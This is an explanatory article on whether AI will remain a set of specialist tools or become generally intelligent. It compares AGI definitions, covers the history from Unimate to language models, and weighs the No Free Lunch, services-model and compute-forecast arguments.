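# Will AI remain a specialist tool for industry and science, or become generally intelligent?

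## What the question asks and where the assumption comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that requires thought when people do it, such as recognizing a face, translating a letter or planning a route. For most of the field's history, its working products were specialist systems, often called narrow AI, which are built and trained for one task or a narrow family of tasks. Since about 2020, general models have joined them. A model is the program produced by training, in which a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit a body of example data. A general model is a single model that people use for many unrelated tasks. The best known are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

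People who extrapolate from specialist systems expect better AI to bring mainly better factory automation and scientific instruments, while those who extrapolate from general models expect AI to match human ability across most cognitive work within decades. AI with that range of ability is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### Reach, breadth and level

The disagreement mixes claims about AI's reach, breadth and level. Reach is the range of sectors and kinds of work in which people use AI. Breadth is the range of unrelated tasks one system can do. Level is how well a system does a task compared with a skilled person. Each can be high while the other two are low.

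Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the marks of such a technology: it improves over time, spreads throughout the economy, and spawns complementary innovations. None of these requires intelligence. Comparing AI to electricity is therefore a claim about how widely AI will be used, and someone who expects only specialist systems can agree with it.

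Enough specialist systems could also cover an economy without any one of them being broad. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening as typical uses of task-specific AI. An employer, a bank and a landlord may each run such a system, and the bank's system is no use to the landlord.

The chatbots of 2023 would attempt a sonnet, a tax question or a computer program on request, but they were not very skilled at most tasks. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) judged that ChatGPT and its rivals matched a typical skilled adult at short essays and simple programming. At most other tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on factual accuracy, they judged the systems only about as good as an unskilled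 person or somewhat better. Later models are much stronger, but the fact that a model will attempt a task is still no evidence that it can do it well.

In these terms, the factory-and-laboratory view predicts limited reach and limited breadth. The AGI view predicts great breadth at a high level of ability, but it does not require reach, because a laboratory could build such a system without anyone using it. A survey that found AI in every industry would count against the prediction of limited reach but would not help settle the dispute over breadth.

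### Three definitions of AGI

Definitions of AGI differ in which people they compare the AI with and which tasks they count, so the same system could meet one definition and fail another.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. The paper takes ten abilities from the theory, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage. Each contributes up to 10% of a total score, and 100% signifies AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing,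 but zero in long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning new things and remember them. These scores predate the models of 2026.

Equal weighting favors breadth, so extra mathematical ability cannot make up for the missing memory. The definition deliberately excludes physical skills and specialized vocational know-how, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the score does not directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points to a remaining ambiguity about whether a system passes if it performs well only when prompted.

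OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used a different test since 2018. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires systems to do better than people, not just match them, but only the word "most" requires breadth. The definition doesn't say that one system must do everything, so read literally, it would include a large enough collection of autonomous specialist systems. It is also unclear whether manual work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

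Morris and colleagues also object to the charter's test because some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as emotional insight, have no well-defined price. They add that economic value seems to require deployment, which law or custom may block even when a system is technically capable. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that nobody could finish the assessment either, because the list of tasks to test keeps growing. OpenAI has not revised the wording in response. Altman (2026) restates the company's AGI mission in *Our principles* but offers no new definition.

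Morris and colleagues, then all at Google DeepMind, rate AI on separate scales for performance and generality, which correspond closely to level and breadth. Performance has five grades above "No AI". Generality is either narrow, meaning a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, meaning a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills.

| Performance | Threshold | Narrow example | General example, 2023 |
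|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly (spelling and grammar) | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structure) | None |

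The scheme has no single threshold for AGI. "Competent AGI" is the level closest to what most people mean by the term, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts it as the meaning of AGI without further qualification. It requires a system to do as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" means that a system's written English, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in the language. Morris and colleagues decline to specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, although they expect the share to be very high. Their breadth scale is also crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a critique by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object that generality comes in degrees and propose five levels of it.

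Google DeepMind researchers have since moved closer to the psychological approach. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing systems on ten mental faculties against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The median for the general population is an easier target than the median for people who practise the skill. The researchers also doubt that existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare systems, can settle the matter. They find large gaps in coverage of attention, learning and social cognition, and many good tests are public, so a model's training data may include the answers.

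An AI system that outperforms people at most paid desk work but cannot retain anything new from one week to the next could meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, if manual work does not count. It would score at most 90% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. A system with a well-educated adult's full range of abilities but no professional training would reach the top of that scale and fall short of the charter's definition. A date or probability for "AGI" therefore means little unless we know which definition it uses.

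### Why the specialist view was reasonable

From the 1960s to the mid-2010s, AI's track record was a good reason to expect it to remain a set of specialist tools. Four machines show why, and for each it helps to distinguish what engineers supplied by hand from what the machine could apply to another task.

The programmed industrial robot came first. In 1961 General Motors put an arm called Unimate to work in a New Jersey plant, where it lifted hot castings out of a die-casting machine. Technicians recorded a sequence of arm positions, and the arm replayed them. Engineers also arranged the surroundings so that each casting arrived in the same place. The robot's whole competence lay in that recording and that arrangement. Had a casting arrived a hand's breadth to the left, the gripper would have closed on air, and a different job needed a new recording and often a new gripper. (Some present-day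 robots learn from camera images and work quite differently.)

Expert systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, stored knowledge instead of movements. MYCIN, a Stanford program, identified the bacteria behind serious infections and recommended antibiotics. Its builders interviewed physicians and wrote what they learned as several hundred if-then rules. A separate piece of software, the inference engine, linked the rules into a chain of reasoning about a patient. Stanford researchers later reused the engine, without MYCIN's rules, for other subjects, including lung disease, but for each new subject someone had to interview experts and write new rules.

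Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on chess knowledge built in by hand, even in its circuits. It examined about 200 million positions a second, looking several moves ahead and discarding lines of play that could not affect its choice. It judged positions with a scoring formula that had some 8,000 parts, many of them for special kinds of position. Its designers tuned the formula on thousands of master games, and grandmasters helped to prepare its library of openings. On each custom chip, the circuit that generated moves was an eight-by-eight grid of logic, laid out like a chessboard. Kasparov later called the machine "as intelligent as your alarm clock". Looking ahead is useful in many games, but a scoring formula about pawns and king safety has no meaning outside chess.

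The same method did not work for Go, because Go has far more possible continuations than chess and nobody knew how to write a good formula for judging a position. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, instead learned to judge positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) describes how one kind of neural network (a model made of many simple connected units) proposed promising moves and another estimated who was winning. They learned from human expert games and from games that the program played against itself. With this guidance, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 while searching about 60,000 positions a second, a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's number.

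Much less of AlphaGo was handmade. People supplied the rules, the search procedure and a description of the board that included details such as the number of free points around each group of stones. Its skill still did not carry over to other tasks, this time because all its training data was Go. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates AlphaGo superhuman at Go and competent at nothing else. DeepMind's next system, AlphaZero, had a learning method that was general in the way MYCIN's engine was. The same method worked for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but engineers trained a separate network for each game.

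Specialization also worked. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that concentrating on narrow tasks made progress tractable, and in the 2023 table above, every system graded Competent or higher is in the narrow column. It was reasonable to expect the next successes to come the same way. But this record could not show that other approaches would fail, because nobody had yet trained a model on a large share of everything people write.

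### How general text displaced single-task language systems

In the mid-2010s, language technology, like the rest of AI, still relied on separate systems for separate tasks. One system translated, another sorted product reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and a third picked out the names of people and companies in news stories. Developers usually built each one from labelled examples, meaning inputs paired with the correct answer, and people did much of the labelling. Wang and colleagues observe that using a task-specific model for a new task usually meant rebuilding it from scratch. Developers could adapt an old model, but starting again was often simpler.

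Pre-training changed the economics of building AI systems. It is a long first stage of training on a very large body of general data, before anyone has chosen a particular use for the model. With text, the model has to predict a hidden word or the next word. The text itself contains the answer, so nobody needs to label anything. Different sentences make very different demands. Filling the gap in "the capital of France is ___" takes a fact, while filling it in "the waiter was rude and the soup was cold, so we left a ___ review" takes a grasp of opinion, which used to be handled by a separate system. Wang and colleagues explain that a model builds an internal representation of words as it learns to make these predictions, and that many later tasks can use the same representation. They leave open whether it amounts to "meaning".

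General models then displaced specialist ones in two steps. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by filling in hidden words. Researchers adapted it through fine-tuning, a shorter second stage of training that adjusts an existing model for a particular task or style of behaviour. Starting from one pre-trained model, BERT's developers set new records on eleven language tasks, including several for which researchers had previously used purpose-built designs. Each task still needed its own fine-tuned copy of the general model, so the finished systems were specialists.

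In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 removed the need for separate copies in many cases. Users could describe a task in ordinary words, perhaps with a few examples, and the same model would attempt it without further training. GPT-3 matched or beat systems fine-tuned for specific tasks on some benchmarks, but fell well short on others. OpenAI then fine-tuned its models to follow instructions in general, which led to ChatGPT in 2022. By then, people could ask one model to translate, summarize, answer questions and write code.

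Language models differ from AlphaGo mostly in their training data. AlphaGo learned only from Go, while a language model trains on text about medicine, law, cooking and programming, and learning about these subjects can help it predict the next word. Its developers did not have to write rules for each subject, as MYCIN's did. This is evidence that language models can cover a broad range of work that people do in text. It doesn't show how well they do that work, and it is weak evidence about work that depends on touch or on measurements nobody has written down. Task-specific systems also remain in use. When the task is fixed and the right answers are on record, as in credit scoring, the owner of a task-specific model can test it directly on the job it is for, an advantage that Wang and colleagues stress.

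## Arguments that capable AI will stay specialized

Banks' continued use of task-specific models for credit scoring is weak evidence about how engineers will build much more capable systems, because credit scoring is an old and well-defined job. In February 2026, Goldfeder and three colleagues argued in detail that those systems will be specialists too. One of the colleagues is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent years leading AI research at Meta. The four researchers give several independent arguments, some much stronger than others.

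### The case from limits and competition

Goldfeder and colleagues begin by denying that humans are general, because most people who talk about general intelligence have human intelligence in mind. They argue that humans seem general only when generality is measured by things humans happen to do, such as planning, walking, handling tools, reasoning about abstractions and training for almost any trade. Their counterexample is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. It is no longer difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does, so Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people. Bats, similarly, navigate by echo at a level that people cannot reach. On this account, evolution made humans very adaptable within the range of tasks that mattered for survival, and poor at much else.

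This is a fair point about the word "general", but it does little to limit what AI could do. A system specialized only in the way people are could still practise law, keep accounts and design experiments.

The argument from finite resources is more direct. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computing power, *E*, and divides it evenly among *n* unrelated tasks. Each task gets *E*/*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows, while a rival who uses all of *E* on one task should do better at it. Goldfeder and colleagues use this reasoning against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task, and it works against those definitions. It is weaker against a definition that covers human cognitive work, because the list of such tasks is long but not infinite. The argument also holds only if nothing learned for one task helps with another, but a system that learns French grammar to translate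 can use it again to summarize.

Learning one task sometimes damages performance on another, which researchers call negative transfer. For example, suppose a model has only one adjustable number, *w*. Its error is (*w* − 1)² on task A and (*w* + 1)² on task B. A specialist can reach zero error by setting *w* to 1 for task A or −1 for task B. A shared model minimizes the total error, 2*w*² + 2, by setting *w* to 0, which leaves an error of 1 on each task because the two tasks push *w* in opposite directions. But the conflict disappears if the model has a second adjustable number and an input that identifies the task.

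Real models have billions of adjustable numbers, and some include a component that routes each query to a subset of them. Goldfeder and colleagues see routing as an acknowledgment that specialization is necessary. They expect that a system that folds both proteins and laundry will not match a protein specialist at proteins unless it has something like separate specialists inside. That exception is a large concession, because a model that routes queries internally is still one system that does many unrelated tasks. The paper contains no measurements of negative transfer in large models. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on a 2017 overview of multi-task learning, which predates large language models, and they accept that training on several tasks can also help when the tasks share structure.

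Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that much of what we mean by "doing anything" is planning, and that planning is intractable in the worst case. STRIPS, a classic way of writing planning problems for a computer, describes a situation as a list of true-or-false facts, and an action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. Thirty facts allow about a billion situations, and each further fact doubles the number. No known method can solve every STRIPS problem in a reasonable time. A planner built for one setting can avoid the worst cases by exploiting regularities in that setting.

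However, worst-case difficulty does not depend on breadth. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is a narrow task, yet every known method that guarantees the shortest route becomes impractically slow on some long lists. Delivery companies manage because a good route is enough. People likewise plan weddings, budgets and building projects without solving the worst case of any of them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that planning is possible in practice. They claim there is no reason to expect broad generality to require few resources, which is true but leaves open how many it requires.

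The last step in their argument draws on biology and economics. Species closely adapted to one niche often outcompete those moderately suited to several, and firms that fall below their market's standard disappear. They argue that AI models face the same pressure, because customers will neglect any that are too costly, unreliable or inaccurate for the job. Their main example of what specialization can achieve is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They accept that methods relying on computing power tend to beat those relying on human expertise, and that engineers may therefore need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein model, but they think the model will still benefit from training on proteins alone.

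Competition favors the system that best fits the job, which could be a general model with suitable instructions, or one that is slightly worse at the task but much more convenient. In language technology, general models displaced many of the separate translators, classifiers and summarizers that customers could choose from. Generalist species such as rats and crows have also survived.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI as the field's goal with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, so it would not need to have every skill at once. They favor building it with pre-training that needs no human labels and with world models, which are learned simulations that a system can use to predict the results of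 its actions. They doubt that any single design will be enough.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues base much of this argument on the No Free Lunch theorem, which they summarize as saying that no single algorithm works best for every problem. David Wolpert published the version about learning from examples in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains what the theorem does and does not establish.

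Take a finite set of possible inputs, and let *f* be a rule that gives each input the label "yes" or "no". A learning algorithm sees the correct labels for some of the inputs, but not all, and guesses the others. Its error is the share of unseen inputs that it gets wrong. Now average this error over every possible rule *f*, counting each rule equally. For any learning algorithm and any incomplete set of examples:

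average error on unseen inputs = 1/2

In other words, no algorithm does better on average than tossing a coin. The result also holds in Wolpert's original version, which allows for labels that are partly random.

A case with three inputs is small enough to check by hand. Suppose there are three kinds of mushroom, A, B and C, and each is either poisonous or not, which makes eight possible labelings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One learner always guesses that C has the same label as B. Another, seemingly perverse learner always guesses the opposite.

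| A | B | C | Guess "same as B" | Guess "opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight cases. A rule that also used A would do no better, because whatever the labels of A and B, C is poisonous in one of the two remaining cases and not in the other.

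The theorem gives no advantage to specialists. A learner designed by mushroom experts also scores one half, and so does one designed for chess. To conclude that specialists do better, we have to add that some labelings are more likely than others and that the specialist's assumptions fit the likely ones. But if some labelings are more likely, a broad learner whose assumptions fit many real tasks can do better too.

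The argument therefore depends on the equal weighting. If all eight labelings are equally likely, A and B carry no information about C, however similar the mushrooms look. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an earlier analysis that described such a world as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Suppose instead that B and C are close relatives, and that the four labelings in which they match have a combined probability of 90%. Guessing "same as B" is then right 90% of the time, and guessing "opposite of B" is right 10% of the time. Wolpert's later account, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), gives a general formula in which how well an algorithm generalizes depends on how closely it is "aligned" with the real world, meaning how far its guesses match the rules that are actually probable.

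Wolpert argued that anyone who departs from equal weighting must justify doing so, since a different weighting could favor either of two algorithms. He did not claim that all algorithms perform equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weighting is itself a strong assumption, which Wolpert has not justified. I think they are right, and in any case a prediction about future AI concerns the actual world, where past examples carry information.

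Without the equal weighting, only a weaker claim holds, which is that any learning algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another does well. Every such algorithm must therefore favor some patterns over others, and none can learn everything learnable. This does not rule out a system that learns accountancy, chemistry and Portuguese. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms do not work from data alone, because the user also supplies a set of candidate rules suited to the problem. One generic algorithm can therefore serve many fields, with different assumptions in each.

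Real tasks may also have enough in common for one set of assumptions to work well on many of them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A short program can produce a repeating pattern, but random noise needs a program about as long as the noise itself. Almost all possible labelings of a dataset are noise. If we write labelings as strings of zeros and ones, fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 digits or more, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Wolpert's average therefore consists almost entirely of problems that nobody could learn or would want to learn. Real datasets are highly structured, and the paper argues that a flexible model that prefers simple patterns can do well on many kinds of them.

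Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had reached a similar conclusion theoretically. They described a learning algorithm that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, performs well on all structured problems. It was inspired by Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that gives more weight to explanations that can be written as short programs, and that no computer can carry out exactly.

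These results are evidence against the claim that different fields require different learning methods. They do not show that one trained model can match the best specialist in every field. Engineers could still train separate models of the single class studied in the 2023 paper, one on proteins and another on prose, just as DeepMind trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess and Go. The theorem does not help decide whether to train one network or many, because that depends on resources and on negative transfer, in which learning one task worsens performance on another.

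### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

The argument reached a wider audience in December 2025, when LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that human generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis agreed that no finite system can do that, and that any practical system must specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He called a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing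 machines. A Turing machine is an abstract computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. People play chess imperfectly, but Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues replied in their paper that they were not confusing the two ideas, because they deny that humans have either kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, and argue that even if they were, brains have finite time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Simple arithmetic supports this. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the number of different rules for sorting those sets into two groups has 309 digits. No brain or computer could store more than a tiny fraction of those rules as separate entries.

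Neither side's argument helps much with the practical question. A home computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited memory and time, so Hassabis's standard does not distinguish a promising architecture from a hopeless one. A brain can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, mainly because nearly all possible problems are patternless. That fraction is therefore no guide to what share of useful human work one system could learn.

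Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "general" means. Hassabis has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Goldfeder and colleagues object that this is not general, because it covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones. They argue that the definition matters because it sets the target for a whole field, and that copying humans is too modest a goal. They do not show that the system Hassabis describes is impossible.

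LeCun also argues that language models become less reliable as their answers get longer. If a model has probability *e* of making a mistake at each step, and nothing corrects its mistakes, the chance that an answer of *n* steps is right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, that is about 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, so it does not describe a model that checks its work and fixes the mistakes it finds. The argument also concerns only one way of building AI, and would apply equally to a specialist system built that way.

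Hassabis and LeCun agree more about current AI than their exchange suggests. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun rejected language models as a path to it. They differ more about the future. Later in 2026, The Decoder reported that Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years.

### Many services in place of one system

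In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way for AI to cover all human tasks without any single system doing them all. He called it Comprehensive AI Services. LessWrong, a forum where researchers discussed the idea, defines a service as an AI system that does a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. Translating a document and recognizing the objects in a photograph are both services.

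Complex services can combine simpler ones, and some services only coordinate others. The collection is comprehensive because it includes services that develop new ones. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new type of scan, and none exists. One service interprets the request and prompts the hospital for missing details. Others generate possible designs, train and test a system, monitor it in use and upgrade it when users report faults. To the hospital, the collection as a whole appears able to do anything, although the scan reader can only read scans.

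Drexler gives several reasons to organize AI in this way. A translation system doesn't need the machinery that developed it, so including it would be wasteful. Developers can pool experience from many copies, as when one central system learns from millions of miles of driving a day. Stable products with a clear purpose are also easier to test before release. His main concern was safety, and he wanted to show that society could have the benefits of very capable AI without building a single agent that pursues open-ended goals and rewrites itself. Whether one trained model can do many tasks is a separate question, although readers often took his report as an answer to both.

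He finished the report shortly before general language models became prominent, and in 2023 critics pointed out that it left out foundation models, the large pre-trained models that developers adapt to many uses, usually at less cost than training a new model for each. If most services are adaptations of a few shared models, a few companies would supply those models, a flaw in one could appear in thousands of products, and many tasks could become automatable at about the same time. Many readers had instead pictured automation spreading gradually from one task to the next, with a separate model trained from scratch for each.

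Defenders answer that the services model does not depend on the number of companies or base models, and that one laboratory could supply all the services. They also expect some specialization to return after training, because a small model adapted to one job costs less to run than a large general one. They add that a system can have broad knowledge and still do a narrow job. In his 2019 report, Drexler suggested that a translation service might benefit from training on very broad collections of text, and from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, while still only translating.

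Given these answers, the model still works as a description of how people might organize and control AI, but it is weaker as a forecast that each AI system will have narrow abilities. If the same trained system translates contracts in one product and writes software in another, the system has broad abilities even though each product is narrow.

### A simulated market of agents

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether competition favors specialists in a small artificial economy of AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. At each step of a task, the agents whose conditions for acting are met enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, so an agent earns money by leaving the task in a state that others will pay to continue from. The last agent to act collects the reward for the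 outcome. Agents also pay rent. The system removes those that run out of money and creates new ones by altering the instructions of rich or failed agents.

In one set of tasks, agents answered research questions about companies' financial filings. Each specialist agent could use only one of four tools. After 30 training tasks, the specialists together scored 60% on the test questions, while a single agent that could use all four tools scored 45%. The test had only 20 questions, so the gap is three questions.

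Qi and colleagues then added an agent with all four tools to the market to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then fell back to a single copy, while the filing-search and web-search specialists grew to roughly five to eight agents each. The researchers attribute this to how the agents' instructions evolved. The generalist's filled up with broad cautions about checking sources and covering every period, while the filing specialist's became precise about its own likely mistakes, such as confusing a company's total with the figure for one division.

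This is weak evidence that capable AI will be specialized. Every agent in the market was the same language model with different written instructions, and the model never changed. The specialists were therefore a general model in narrow roles, and a long, unfocused set of instructions lost ground. The result comes from one kind of task and 30 training examples, under auction rules that the researchers chose. In the mathematics tasks, the specialists averaged 43.9% and beat the single agent's 51.9% only in their best run, which scored 57.0%.

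Some of the results support the opposite view. In the part of the economy that handled a set of scientific questions, success came from an agent whose methods had become more general. An early success took ten steps and five kinds of agent, including repeated checks by a verifier. A later one took three steps, because the agent that did the reasoning had acquired instructions to check its own work. Those instructions developed largely on problems in physics, chemistry and pharmacology, and then helped with spectroscopy and protein purification.

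### Specialized AI could still do most human work

LeCun's group and Drexler both expect AI to surpass people at most of the tasks that matter. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence could, by definition, learn to outdo humans at anything humans can do. Drexler assumes that advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including AI research, and he expects the AI services he describes to become superhuman eventually. Together, those services might meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

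Their arguments are therefore about how broad each AI system will be and how engineers will divide work among systems. A law firm that uses a different superhuman specialized system for each of research, drafting and billing is as thoroughly automated as one that uses a single model for everything. Anyone who expects AI to remain mostly a matter of factory automation and scientific instruments needs other grounds, such as evidence that the technology will not work in other sectors or that employers there will not use it.

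## Arguments that one system will come to cover most cognitive work

Neither the No Free Lunch theorem nor Drexler's services model rules out a single system that does most cognitive work, but that is no reason to expect one. People who expect one cite how models learn, the economics of building them, the example of the human brain and the growing use of AI in AI research.

### Prediction rewards skills that many tasks share

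During training, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Its penalty, in bits, is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose an invoice lists items at $412 and $365, and the next entry is the total. A model that cannot add might give equal probability to a thousand plausible numbers, for a penalty of about 10 bits. A model that gives $777 a probability of 99% incurs a penalty of about 0.01 bits.

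Learning a single procedure for addition uses far less of the model's capacity than memorizing the answers for all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. The procedure also reduces the penalty on recipes, census reports, physics homework and other texts that contain sums like this one. Training therefore tends to favor procedures that are useful for many kinds of text. For example, keeping track of who knows what helps the model predict novels, court transcripts and football reports. Training on images can favor shared skills too, because recognizing what is in a photograph helps a model predict both its caption and a missing patch of it.

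But training a model to predict data can only teach it skills that leave traces in that data. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay by a journalist and an AI researcher, argues that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without writing it down and often couldn't write it down if they tried. A detailed recipe and a well-equipped kitchen do not make a novice a good cook. In their own jobs, the two writers were often surprised by questions that an expert could answer well but that had no good answer online or in books. They concluded that AI might have to learn such things on the job, and they found it hard to imagine an AI learning to run a multinational company or teach a child to swim that way.

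Developers have since partly answered this objection with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model can therefore learn methods that nobody wrote down. This works best when a computer can check the result quickly, for example by running a program's tests. The objection is still strong for work whose results take years to appear or are open to dispute, such as managing people or choosing a research field.

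### Sharing the cost of one model

The economic argument holds even if a general model is no better than a specialist at any single task. Let *F* be the cost of building the general model, *a* the cost of adapting it to one task, and *s* the cost of building a specialist system for one task from scratch. Covering *N* tasks costs *N* × *s* with specialists and *F* + *N* × *a* with the general model. The two are equal when

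*N* = *F* / (*s* − *a*)

Suppose the general model costs $1 billion, a specialist model for one task costs $2 million, and adapting the general model to a task costs $0.2 million. Each adaptation saves $1.8 million, so the general model is cheaper overall from the 556th task onward. These figures are illustrative, and the break-even point is sensitive to them.

| Assumption changed | Tasks needed |
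|---|---|
| None | 556 |
| Specialist costs $20 million | 51 |
| Adaptation costs $1.5 million | 2,000 |
| General model costs $10 billion | 5,556 |
| Specialist costs $0.3 million | 10,000 |

The $10 billion row is plausible because developers spend money on more than the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, while the other 90% went into experiments. Some of those experiments also help with later models, so charging them all to one model would overstate its cost.

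Building the general model uses up *F*, so a company choosing a tool for its first task or its 557th compares only the cost of adapting that model with the cost of building something new. This helps explain why general models spread so quickly through language technology, where many tasks were small and each would once have needed its own labelled data.

But the formula leaves out the cost of running the system. If each query costs one cent more on the general model than on a small specialist, the $1.8 million saving disappears after 180 million queries. A search engine or card-payment network can quickly reach that number, but a museum cataloguing its letters never would. General models are therefore cheaper for the many tasks that people do occasionally, while specialists are cheaper for a few tasks done at enormous volume. AI that writes software could also make specialists cheaper to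 build, as the last row of the table shows.

This is a good argument that companies will start from a few shared models. It is weaker evidence that any of those models will do most cognitive work well, since a mediocre general model could also be the cheapest option for hundreds of undemanding tasks.

### The brain as an existence proof

A human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, can learn law, carpentry and Portuguese. A single physical system can therefore have a broad range of abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that this range should be called "general", but the argument depends only on the range that people have. An artificial system with the same range is possible unless the brain relies on some process that no machine can reproduce.

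This doesn't establish when anyone will build such a system. Compute-based forecasts estimate that date from how much calculation the system would need and when somebody could afford it. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ basic arithmetic operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, though he thought the amount needed could be several factors of ten higher or lower.

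Ajeya Cotra, then at the same foundation, used this work in a forecast the same year. She also had to estimate how much calculation it would take to train the system, and she considered several reference points, or anchors. One was a human lifetime of learning, which comes to 10²⁴ operations if the brain performs 10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Another was all the calculation that animal nervous systems did over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. For estimates between these two, she assumed a neural network with roughly the brain's capacity and used trends in machine learning to estimate how much training it would need.

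Cotra then projected how fast computing would become cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount of computing needed, and how much the richest project would be willing to spend. These projections gave a year for each anchor when a project could afford the training. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, and her median estimate was around 2050.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of anchor. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown at least fourfold a year, and that each year algorithms need only a third as much computing as the year before to get the same result. Together, these trends make training about 12 times more effective every year. At that pace, it would take about 16 years to get from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms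 kept improving at the same rate, it would take about 36 years.

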